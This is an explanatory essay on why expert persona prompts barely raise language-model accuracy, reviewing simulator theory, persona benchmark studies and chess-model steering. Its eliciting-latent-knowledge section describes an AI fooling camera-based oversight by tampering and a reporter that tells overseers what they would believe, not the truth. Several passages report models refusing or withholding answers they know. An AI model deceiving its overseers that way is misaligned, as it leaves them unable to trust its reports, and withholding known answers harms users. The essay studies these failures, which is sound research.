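# Why expert personas barely improve language models: three explanations and how to test them

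## What a persona prompt asks of a model, and why a null result needs explaining

A persona prompt assigns a language model an identity, such as "You are a world-class physics expert". People put one before a question hoping the model will answer as that person would, and so give a better answer. On questions with known answers, an expert persona usually changes accuracy very little.

This null result matters beyond prompt wording because AI systems increasingly do work that people cannot easily check. Some researchers hope to check it by having a model predict what a wiser or better-informed person would say about it. An expert persona is a small, crude version of that request. It may fail because the model already answers as well as anyone it can imitate, because the people whose writing it learned from had no knowledge that it lacks, or because it has learned more than the prompt brings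 out. How the same failure can have such different causes depends on what language models learn to do.

### Predicting text by guessing at its writer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of documents until it does this well, and the result is called a base model. The documents come from people who disagree with one another and know different things, so a good prediction depends on who is writing. For example, to plausibly continue a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model needs some idea of what else a person who believes this would believe.

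The rutabaga example comes from *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), which also includes a toy case where the guessing is easy to see. The case is an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, contradictions included. Each article has one unnamed author, who writes only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the rest only with an O-type author. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type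 articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

So a network that never saw an author's name learned to tell authors apart, and an experimenter could make it imitate one of them. The toy setup also has a built-in limit. Suppose some of A's propositions and some of B's are false. No author on the committee knows which, so no article separates the true propositions from the false ones. Even a network that imitates the committee perfectly has no author to imitate who could separate them.

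As a formula, the idealised picture is a weighted sum over possible writers:

P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(writer | text so far) × P(next word | writer, text so far)

One factor in the formula is the guess about who is writing, and the other is the prediction of what that writer would put next. Real networks may not compute the two separately, but in the formula a prompt acts on the guess about the writer. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) compared a base model to a superposition of authors and derived from this a "subtractive" approach to prompting, in which added detail rules out unwanted authors.

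A character's answer can also differ from what the model can work out. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story made Pat a physicist, the model had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When Pat was instead someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the bowling ball would land first, then explained in the narration why this was wrong.

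### One default character, and a line that asks for another

A base model may continue a question with an answer, five more questions or the rest of a forum thread. Developers therefore post-train it by reinforcing helpful and accurate replies in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training keeps this mechanism but refines one character, the Assistant. The Assistant then supplies the default answer, which is the one the model gives when the prompt specifies no persona. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is.

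In three models that Anthropic examined, the main direction of variation among personas ran from evaluators, consultants and analysts at one end to ghosts, hermits and leviathans at the other. The trained Assistant was close to the consultants. A user who adds "You are an expert" may therefore be asking for a manner the model already has, although a similar manner does not imply similar accuracy.

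A persona prompt is meant to move weight in the formula from the default character to a more accurate writer. This can raise accuracy only if the model can imitate such a writer, the default character answers less accurately than that writer would, and the wording of the prompt shifts the weight.

There was once decent evidence that this could happen. Andreas describes experiments by Lin, Hilton and Evans on TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen so that the most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of answers were truthful. With a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the figure rose to 58%, and with a prompt full of conspiracy theories it fell below 20%. The professor persona can't explain the whole gain, since the helpful prompt also contained truthful answers to unrelated questions and a description of someone who wanted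 to tell the truth. TruthfulQA is also unusually well suited to personas, because it penalises a model for imitating the wrong sort of writer. Choosing a better writer to imitate corrects that fault but doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a prompt gives a predictive model evidence only that certain text appeared, and cannot make that text true. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", meaning the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The model wrote that there is no single solution, a reasonable guess at what such a document would contain. When they presented the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, which works on the problem, the model wrote as if it were presenting a solution. Hubinger and colleagues could not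 tell whether this was the model's best attempt at one. The prompt "You are a world-class physics expert" raises the same doubt, because people who describe themselves that way in writing are not reliably experts.

### The guarded diamond

A model that correctly predicts what a person would say can still be wrong about the world. The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, which produces footage that looks just as good.

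The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not predict what the doctored camera will show. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the training answers, but only for situations simple enough that they can be confident in those answers.

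Two quite different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator reads off what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. A human simulator takes the predicted footage, works out what a person watching it would conclude, and reports that. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (the initials stand for "eliciting latent knowledge") bring out the difference with a pair of worlds that look identical on camera:

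| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it and the camera was hacked | A diamond | Yes | No |

If people judge every case in the training set correctly, the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers, so the labels don't favor either one. If people mislabel a case with a hacked camera, training rewards the human simulator for reproducing their mistake and penalizes the direct translator's correct answer.

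*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves both halves of this argument as theorems. The paper defines an honest answer as the one to which the system assigns the highest probability, and a robustly capable system as one that acts optimally however its environment shifts. If an evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable system ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator. In the paper's example, an engineer labels code as correct or faulty and gets every label right. A system trained on those labels might learn to detect faults, or it might learn to predict the engineer's verdict. The two systems would give different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for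 the engineer to notice.

The theorem about the faultless evaluator covers training methods that don't favour one equally capable system over another. Real training might favour honest reporting, for example because it is simpler. So the theorem rules out a guarantee of honest reporting but doesn't establish how often human simulators would arise in practice.

There is also some disagreement over what a human simulator is. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the reporter may simply learn to reason for itself at a human level, because that is easier than translating the predictor's unfamiliar concepts. Such a reporter could be sincere and still fail on questions beyond human ability. The paper rejects the view that a human simulator is a flatterer, which has the true answer but says what people want to hear. The same ambiguity applies to an expert persona. When it gets a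 hard question wrong, we can't tell from the transcript whether the model had the answer and left it out, as with Pat and the bowling ball, or never applied anything better than an expert's reasoning to the question.

### Simulating a better judge

If a model is going to report what some judge would believe, an obvious step is to pick a better judge, meaning a real or imagined assessor who is right more often than the people available to supervise the model. For example, a security engineer might notice a hacked camera in the vault footage that a casual viewer misses.

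Christiano and colleagues extend this idea by considering three increasingly capable judges who could supply better training answers. The first operated the vault and planned the trick, so they know about it. The second has AI assistants that have greatly extended human science. The third has adopted whatever picture of the world makes the best predictions. Each catches frauds that would fool a less capable judge. But with either of the first two, a reporter can still pass training by imitating the judge, and it will then miss any tampering that relies on physics the judge does not understand. The third judge may be unable to answer the question at all, because the most predictive picture of the world may have no concept like "diamond".

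These are deliberately worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy once they find any plausible case in which it fails. Someone with more modest aims might accept a simulated judge who beats the available humans most of the time. Hubinger and colleagues are closer to this approach. They propose to get useful work from predictive models by asking for the output of people in favourable circumstances, such as researchers who have had longer to work on a problem. One variant is to ask for what a particular researcher will write some years from now, and *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers* argues that near dates are much safer to ask for than distant ones.

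The approach has a limit that matters for personas. Hubinger and colleagues note that even if a model has a superhuman ability, a prompt set in the present will not elicit it if nobody alive could plausibly display it. The model will predict human-level performance, because that is what would appear in such a text. To find out how far to push, they suggest writing a list of increasingly demanding conditions, measuring performance under each in turn, and stopping when it no longer improves. Their motive is safety, since requesting something no human could write makes the model more likely to predict the output of an AI, possibly a hostile one. The same procedure describes a persona experiment, in which the list starts with no persona and moves on to a student, a professor and a world-leading authority.

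Such experiments are easy to run because they need only a set of questions with an answer key, one sentence to swap in and out, and a count of correct answers. Oversight would need simulation to work where there is no answer key and failure would be hard to notice, so it makes sense to test it first where failure is visible. Success on exam questions would not show that a model can simulate judges wiser than any human. But if a model gains nothing from playing a physicist on physics questions, there is little reason to expect much from playing a sage. How much this counts against the proposal depends on why the persona didn't help.

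### Four accuracies and three explanations

The possible reasons become easier to separate with four numbers, all measured on the same set of questions.

- Default accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right with no persona.
- Best-persona accuracy is the highest share it gets right under any persona prompt.
- Best-elicited accuracy is the highest share that any method of elicitation reaches. Elicitation means getting a model to use knowledge or ability it already has, by prompting, by fine-tuning (a little further training) or by reading its internal states.
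- Writers' accuracy is the share that the training writers, the people whose text the model learned to predict, would get right themselves.

The elicitation gap is best-elicited accuracy minus best-persona accuracy. It cannot be negative, because persona prompts are themselves a form of elicitation. Methods that give the model new answers do not count towards the gap. Fine-tuning is hard to classify, because a few examples may show the model what is wanted, while many may teach it the subject. It is fairer to measure writers' accuracy by the best group of writers who left enough text for a model to imitate than by the average writer, because the prompt asks for an expert.

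According to the ceiling explanation, personas do not help because the model already answers by default as the best judge it can play. In that case, default, best-persona and best-elicited accuracy are all close. The model may well be more accurate than the people who wrote its training text, because different writers make different mistakes and a model that has learned from all of them can settle on the answer they tend to share.

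According to the missing-knowledge explanation, personas do not help because the model knows no more than the people who wrote its training text, so it cannot play a better judge than they are. The same three accuracies would still be close together, but this time at or below the writers' own level.

The hidden-knowledge explanation is that the model has knowledge that persona prompts don't elicit. A large elicitation gap would be evidence for this, regardless of how the writers would have scored.

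Suppose a model gets 70% of some set of questions right by default and 71% under its best persona. Each explanation can accommodate that:

| Explanation | Default | Best persona | Best by any method | Training writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 70 | 71 | 72 | 55 |
| Missing knowledge | 70 | 71 | 72 | 72 |
| Hidden knowledge | 70 | 71 | 85 | Any value |

The writers' ignorance could well be what limits the model to 72 if they also score 72, but it can't be if they score 55, because the model already outscores them. Under both explanations, the model has no better judgment for a prompt to bring out, but the explanations differ on what sets the limit. If some other method reaches 85, the model was capable of much more, and the persona prompts fell 14 points short.

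A persona experiment measures only the first two columns, whose values don't change from row to row. Scores of 70 and 71 are consistent with any best-elicited accuracy from 71 to 100 and with any writers' accuracy. Testing more personas and more questions would estimate the two scores more precisely, which is worth doing because a score of 70% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. But it would not measure best-elicited accuracy or writers' accuracy.

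A high score is more conclusive than a low one. If a method reaches 85 without teaching the model anything, that refutes the ceiling and missing-knowledge explanations for those questions. A best result of 72 doesn't refute any explanation as decisively, because it is only the best so far and a later method may score higher.

Different explanations can hold for different questions. A model might answer school physics as well as any physicist it could imitate, have nobody to imitate on a problem that no writer has solved, and register a bug in a program without mentioning it. Averaging over a set of questions can hide these differences. If half the questions follow the ceiling row of the table and half follow the hidden-knowledge row, best-elicited accuracy averages 78.5 and the elicitation gap averages 7.5 points, although neither half has a gap of that size. If half follow the ceiling row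 and half follow the missing-knowledge row, the writers average 63.5 against the model's 72. The whole set then looks like a case of the ceiling explanation, even though the writers' knowledge limits the model on half of the questions.

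## What persona experiments have found on questions with known answers

Most of the evidence comes from four studies that compare models' accuracy with and without a persona. All four found that an expert persona seldom makes a model much more accurate, but their results differ on whether the small effect is a gain or a loss. The study with the hardest questions would probably not have detected a modest gain.

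### Expert roles on exam questions

*Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?* (Zheng, Pei and Jurgens, 2023) tested 162 roles, from chemist and lawyer to grandmother, best friend and chatbot, on questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The 2023 draft reported that giving the model a role raised accuracy by at least 20% compared with asking the question alone. But the 2024 revision, which used nine models and 2,410 questions, found that most roles made no significant difference and none helped consistently. The revision kept only one of the three original models and added newer ones from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, so the different result may partly reflect changes in the models.

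The revised experiment used about 14 million prompts, combining four wordings of each role with nine models and 2,410 questions. Accuracy was only about 0.4 percentage points higher with a role from the question's own field than with a role from another field. The newer models had to reply with the option number alone, so a role could not help them by encouraging more careful written reasoning.

In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) used harder questions and stronger models. They tested six models from OpenAI and Google, some of which, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, reason at length before answering. One set of questions was GPQA Diamond, 198 multiple-choice problems in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with a PhD in the field score about 65%. The other was 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options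 per question. They chose those subjects partly because models scored lower on them, which left more room for improvement. They asked each question 25 times with each prompt.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona significantly beat the baseline on any model. Telling the model it was a physics expert did not help even on physics questions. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona, and Basil and colleagues counted nine significant losses. However, their baseline system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the question, already called the model "a very intelligent assistant". The experiment therefore measures what a world-class expert persona adds to that description, which may be less than it would add to a prompt without one. Zheng and colleagues gave most of their models no such description in the control condition and still found no consistent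 benefit.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report an outright loss. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a persona. It fell to 68.0% with a persona of a few words, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a description about 30 times as long. They ran all 14,042 test questions, so chance is an unlikely cause. They also compared matched personas with the average of all twelve personas in their set, most of which had nothing to do with any given question:

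| Model | No persona | Average of all personas | Matched persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 35.1 | 34.4 |

Every model lost accuracy, by 1.4 to 22 points, and some of that loss has little to do with expertise. Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, instead of asking it to write an answer. This rules out refusals as an explanation for the drop, but anything that biases a model towards one letter can still cause it.

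This may have happened to Llama-3.1-8B on social-science questions, where accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Guessing would earn 25%, so lost knowledge alone cannot account for the score. For two of MMLU's four subject areas, including social science, Hu and colleagues used a description of a helpful assistant instead of a specialist. The comparison also replaces each model's default system prompt with the persona, and for Llama-3.1-8B an empty system prompt alone lowered the score by 4.4 points.

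Hu and colleagues conjecture that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. This fits the fact that personas improved some other behaviour. A "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of jailbreak attempts that the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. Expert personas also raised scores, given by another language model, for writing, role-play and extracting information from text. The writing gains look fragile, since with the matched persona Qwen2.5-7B's writing score rose only from 7.2 to 7.3 out of 10 and Mistral-7B's fell from 8.05 to 7.45.

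### Where expert personas did help

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reported results more favorable to expert personas. They tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions in all, covering factual knowledge, logic puzzles and mathematics. Some personas, such as an expert in biology, stayed the same for a whole task. For other personas, they used a language model to identify the expertise each question called for at three levels of detail, such as history, ancient history and Minoan civilization.

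Accuracy rose or did not change significantly on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B benefited most. The tailored experts did not significantly lower its accuracy on any task, and those with the middle level of detail raised it on 10 of the 27 tasks (37%). At a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce fewer than one such improvement on average, so this is a real effect of the prompt. Gemma-2-27b did much worse. The most specialised experts lowered its accuracy on 22% of the tasks and raised it on 11%.

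The gains may not have come from playing an expert, because a tailored persona also carries information about the question. Calling a model an expert in elastic collisions, for example, indicates which part of physics to use. Some personas came close to stating the task. One task asks the model to answer from a passage that contradicts real-world facts. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the persona-writing model several examples, including an expert in applying information from a passage even where it conflicts with prior knowledge. That hint would probably help a person too, expert or not. Expert personas never hurt any model's performance on this task, whereas on physics and engineering they tended to hurt it or have no effect.

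The average effects were small. Each step in the expert's specialization, from broad to focused to niche, was associated with a gain of 0.8 points, and each step closer to the question's subject with a gain of 0.2 points. The fixed experts, which most resemble the prompts people write, had a positive average effect, but it was too small to distinguish from zero.

Basil and colleagues also found that five expert personas all raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro, with the engineering expert raising it by 8.9 points. All five comparisons use the same baseline, so they are not independent evidence, and a baseline that was low by chance would make every persona appear to help. But the layperson and toddler personas scored below that baseline, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. Basil and colleagues call the result a possible quirk of one model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash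 showed nothing similar.

Hu and colleagues found another kind of gain in the last two models in the table, which are small models trained on written-out reasoning from a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. Personas lowered their MMLU scores but raised their scores on some open-ended problems. On reasoning problems, R1-Llama-8B scored 5.35 out of 10 with no persona, 6.24 averaged over all the personas and 6.35 with the matching one. On coding, the corresponding scores for R1-Qwen-7B were 5.10, 6.33 and 6.55. Irrelevant personas thus gave most of the benefit of relevant ones, which suggests that the expertise in the prompt contributed little to any gain. Hu and colleagues conclude that extra text of almost any kind triggers longer or better reasoning in these models. Each category had only ten problems, with margins of error around a point, so even the gains are uncertain.

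### Asking for someone who knows less

Basil and colleagues also told the models to be a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, or a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". On GPQA Diamond, all three personas lowered the accuracy of o4-mini, and the toddler persona also lowered that of GPT-4o. The toddler persona lowered accuracy in four of the six models studied, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the online journal of the business school where the researchers work. In one odd exception, the young child persona raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on GPQA Diamond by 9.8 points, more than the engineering expert persona raised that of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the other benchmark.

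Luz de Araujo and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern when they described the model as uneducated or as having a primary, middle-school, high-school, college or graduate education. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 points per step, which comes to 3.5 points from the lowest level to the highest, though the graduate persona did not quite fit the pattern.

The models may have been imitating ignorance, but a persona can also lower accuracy in other ways, such as by making a model refuse to answer. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert persona from the wrong field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts per question, usually on the ground that it lacked the relevant expertise. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly.

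A persona can also lower accuracy by distracting the model. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models a name or a favourite colour, neither of which implies any lack of knowledge, and accuracy dropped by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure overstates the usual effect, because their measure takes the worst result among twelve names or six colours. If twelve names had no effect on accuracy but each score had a random error of 2 points, the worst score would still be about 3 points below normal on average. Random error of that size cannot explain a drop of almost 30 points, so some irrelevant details do disrupt some models.

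A related experiment shows how a model can withhold an answer it would otherwise give. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) described the person asking the question and left the model's role unchanged. When the description was irrelevant to the question, Claude Sonnet 3's accuracy on trivia fell from 87.6% to 60.0%. For example, the model correctly named the Danube when asked about a river without a user description. When the user was described as an orthodontist, it replied that its knowledge centred on dentistry. The newer Claude Sonnet 3.5 lost only half a percentage point on the same test.

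Low-knowledge personas do not always lower accuracy by much. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, asked models to take a Norwegian reading test as a typical pupil aged 10 or 11, and told them that the pupil might not always be right. Real pupils in grades 4 to 6 averaged 68.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% as a pupil and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.5%. Balog and Bakken give no scores without the persona, but the persona can have lowered GPT-5.4's score by at most 2.6 points, because no score can exceed 100%.

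People who build simulated pupils have the same difficulty. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes how hard it is to make a model "unknow" something by giving it a less educated persona. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) examines transcripts in which simulated primary-school pupils, running on GPT-4o and GPT-5.3-chat, showed knowledge or reasoning that their profiles ruled out. It includes only transcripts with at least one such lapse, so it does not measure how common lapses are.

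The type of task probably explains part of the disagreement. In a reading test the answer is in the passage, so a model that reads the passage is unlikely to get it wrong unless it does so deliberately. In GPQA Diamond the model must work out the answer from what it knows, and a persona that leads it to reason less carefully could easily lower its accuracy. Telling a model to answer as a toddler is also a far more extreme instruction than telling it to answer as a typical ten-year-old. Low-knowledge personas often hurt accuracy on the multiple-choice science and law questions, but this isn't a general rule about language models.

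### How large a gain could the tests have missed?

"No significant improvement" can mean that a persona has no effect or that the test was too small to detect one. Basil and colleagues report confidence intervals that indicate how large an effect their tests could detect. The young child persona gained 9.8 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4), and the engineering expert persona gained 8.9 points on Gemini 2.0 Flash (3.3 to 14.8). These intervals extend roughly 6 to 7 points either side of the estimate.

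The interval is that wide, even with 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA Diamond alone, because those answers come from only 198 questions. If the answers were independent and the model got half of them right, the interval for a difference between two prompts would extend only 2 points either side. Asking the same question 25 times gives a good estimate of how often the model gets that question right, but not of how a persona would affect other questions. Narrowing the interval would therefore require more questions rather than more repetitions.

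If an expert persona added 3 points and the interval extended 6.7 points on either side of the estimate, the experiment would find a significant gain only about 14% of the time. If the other comparisons were about as imprecise, a null result for any one model and persona would be likely whether the true gain was zero or 3 points.

The study's results as a whole are more informative than any one comparison. Excluding Gemini 2.0 Flash, Basil and colleagues found no significant gains from expert personas and nine significant losses on MMLU-Pro. If expert personas added 3 points everywhere, most of the significant results should have been gains. The comparisons share questions and baselines, so they can't be counted as independent, but a general benefit of several points is still hard to reconcile with these results.

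The larger studies, by Zheng and colleagues (2,410 questions), Hu and colleagues (14,042) and Luz de Araujo and colleagues (21,575), narrow the estimate further. On older and mostly smaller models, they found that the effect of relevant expertise ranged from a clear loss to a gain of about one point. A one-point gain would be worth having if it had no downside, though confirming it would take thousands of questions. It would still be far less than overseers would want from a simulated better judge.

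A benchmark can also hide a gain by being too easy. If the default answer is right 97% of the time, no persona can add more than 3 points, and some of those may be errors in the answer key, which more knowledge can't recover. On the reading test, even a model told to read like a child got nearly everything right, so a literature professor persona could not have done visibly better. This is a limit of the test, and it is easy to confuse with the ceiling explanation, which is that the model has no better judge to play. A model that scores 97% on an easy test might still gain a great deal from a persona on a hard one.

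Lennart Meincke, who co-authored *Playing Pretend*, told Knowledge at Wharton that people assumed personas would help when language models first appeared, "but it matters less today". He may be right that personas make less difference to newer models. But the questions that once separated good prompts from bad ones also became easier for models as they improved, and either change could shrink the effect measured on a fixed set of questions.

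### The best of 162 roles

Zheng and colleagues did get a large improvement from personas when they selected the best-performing role for each question. Accuracy rose well above the control for all four models they tried this on. They present this as an upper bound, on the view that some persona can lead to the right answer for each question. The gain is not necessarily evidence that the models have hidden knowledge that the right persona would let them use.

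A model that guesses would produce the same result. Suppose it knows the answer to 70% of four-option questions and guesses at random on the other 30%. Any single role then scores 77.5% on average. If the guesses under different roles are independent, choosing the best of k roles after looking at the answer key gives

accuracy = 0.70 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.75^k)

The share of questions that at least one role answers correctly rises to 93% with five roles and 98% with ten. With 162 roles, the chance that all of them miss a given question is about 6 in 10²¹, so the share is effectively 100%, even though the model can answer only 70% of the questions without guessing.

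Zheng and colleagues found that most roles got largely the same questions right, especially in the newer models. Because the roles don't guess independently, the best-of-162 score is lower than the formula predicts, but that doesn't make it better evidence. A fair comparison would ask each question 162 times without a persona, with some randomness in the answers, and then use the answer key in the same way. Only an advantage over that score could be due to the personas.

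A method that picked the right role without seeing the answer would be evidence that personas can help. Zheng and colleagues tried several ways to do this. They picked the role most similar in meaning to the question, trained a classifier to recognise the subject and assign a suitable expert, and trained another to predict directly which roles would succeed. Most of these methods did only marginally better than a randomly chosen role, and for Qwen2.5-72B they did worse.

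The same caution applies to individual questions. Basil and colleagues observe that a persona can cause a large change in accuracy on one question while the average stays the same, and they recommend trying several prompts for a specific use. Personas probably do cause some of these changes, but many would appear without any persona. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 25 attempts with the same prompt will differ by 28 points or more about one time in fifteen. Across 198 such questions, about thirteen would show a difference that large by chance.

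### Newer models and open-ended work

None of the four studies tested a model released in 2026. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, but on tasks without an answer key. They took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and made a second version of each without the role. Another language model then graded the answers to both versions against the same checklists.

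With the persona, answers from seven of the eight models scored higher for expert depth. In one case, adding "as a data scientist" to a request about detecting sepsis turned a generic plan into one that warned about giving fluids to patients with brain injuries. The main grader, a Qwen model, scored correctness higher with a persona for seven models and 4.6 points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when Ji and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude models regrade a sample of 200 pairs, the overall effect on correctness was positive with some graders and negative with others. So these scores don't show whether personas make new models more accurate.

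The drawbacks of personas were easier to measure. When requests included constraints that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing exactly eight sentences, personas lowered the share of answers that met all their constraints by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. Answers with personas also tended to be longer and to include more unsupported details, often statistics or the names of institutions. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that expert roles made answers deeper but less clear.

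People may keep recommending expert personas partly because the answers look more expert. A reader without an answer key sees the added depth and detail but can't easily tell that accuracy hasn't changed. A persona could also lower a benchmark score by disturbing the required format, even though the model's knowledge is unchanged.

### Easier to lower than to raise

Expert personas rarely raise accuracy on questions with known answers, and low-knowledge personas often lower it. These losses show that a persona can change the answer itself as well as its style. A model that ignored the persona would be as accurate when told to play a toddler as when told to play a physicist.

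But some asymmetry is to be expected. A model that scores 70% on four-option questions can gain at most 30 points, but it can lose 45 before it reaches chance. More importantly, a model needs no extra knowledge to play someone who knows less. It can reason carelessly, decline to answer or replace the right answer with a wrong one. An expert persona can raise the score only if the model has better answers than it gives by default and the prompt can elicit them. All three explanations are therefore consistent with the toddler persona scoring badly, but they differ over why the physicist persona scores no better than the default.

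## Chess models, where the skill being imitated can be measured

In chess, researchers can measure both a model's skill and the skill of the people it imitates, whereas a benchmark measures only how often the model is right. Online sites publish billions of games with the players' Elo ratings, which are based on past results and can be used to predict scores between players. According to *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), a player with a 200-point advantage wins about 75% of the time. Researchers can use a strong chess program, called an engine, to evaluate each of the model's moves, and can rate the model by having it play against an engine of known strength.

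More generally, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Read backwards, the formula turns a score into a rating difference. This helps because two extra points are harder to gain at 95% than at 50%.

### Adding and subtracting skill

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small networks on 16 million human games from the site Lichess. Each game was a string of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks learned only to predict the next character, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. By the tenth turn, all 100 games in a random sample differed from every game in the training data, so the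 network wasn't repeating memorized games.

Weak and strong players choose different moves, so a network would predict moves better if it estimated the player's skill. Karvonen looked for such an estimate with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input. Using activations from between turns 25 and 35, the probe distinguished players rated below 1,550 from players rated above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on a network with random weights reached 69.3%, so part of the 90.5% does not depend on what the trained network learned.

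A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Karvonen tested whether changing the activations would change the play. He averaged the activations across 2,000 games by strong players and across 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted the weak average from the strong one to get a steering vector for skill. Adding this vector to the activations pushes the network towards its usual state when strong players are moving, and subtracting it pushes the other way. In the weighted sum over possible writers, this amounts to changing the weights directly instead of through a prompt.

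The networks then played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of the engine Stockfish, which has a rating of roughly 1,300. Some games began from the normal position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the networks' scores in percent:

| Network and start | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
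| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

From the normal start, adding skill to the larger network raised its strength by about 23 Elo points, and subtracting skill lowered it by about 490. Expert and low-knowledge personas show the same lopsided pattern. The gain of 2.7 percentage points from adding skill is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, but Karvonen reports the best of several settings, which tends to exaggerate a small effect.

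The loss should also be interpreted with some caution. The best setting for adding skill changed layers 11 to 15, while the best one for subtracting it changed layers 1 to 15, so the two interventions were not equal and opposite. Karvonen checked that the altered networks still made legal moves at least 98% of the time, but a network can make legal moves and still play badly because the intervention has disrupted it, rather than because it is imitating a weak player.

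### One ceiling, and one case of unused ability

From a normal start, the network already seems to play about as well as it can. Pushing it towards stronger players barely helped, although the training data included plenty of them. Karvonen suggests this is because the average rating in the training games was 1,690, which is higher than the network could reach. If so, an ordinary opening already leads the network to imitate a better player than it can match, and pushing it towards an even better one would change little.

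Comparing the two networks supports this. The 16-layer network scored 20 points more than the 8-layer one even though both learned from identical games, so the players' ignorance can't have held the smaller network back. It was more likely limited by its own capacity to learn from the games, which a persona can't increase.

After 20 random moves, adding the skill vector raised the larger network's score from 16.7% to 43.2%, a gain of about 230 Elo points. Karvonen suggests that the network infers from such an opening that the players are weak, and so predicts weak moves for the rest of the game. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. If this is right, the random moves acted as an unintended low-knowledge persona, and the vector partly cancelled it. The rise in score is stronger evidence for this than the probe result, because the vector contains no information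 about the position on the board, whereas the probe was trained on ordinary games and might label any bizarre position low-skill. The steered network still did much worse than from the normal start, either because the vector only partly offset the effect of the random moves or because the positions were unfamiliar.

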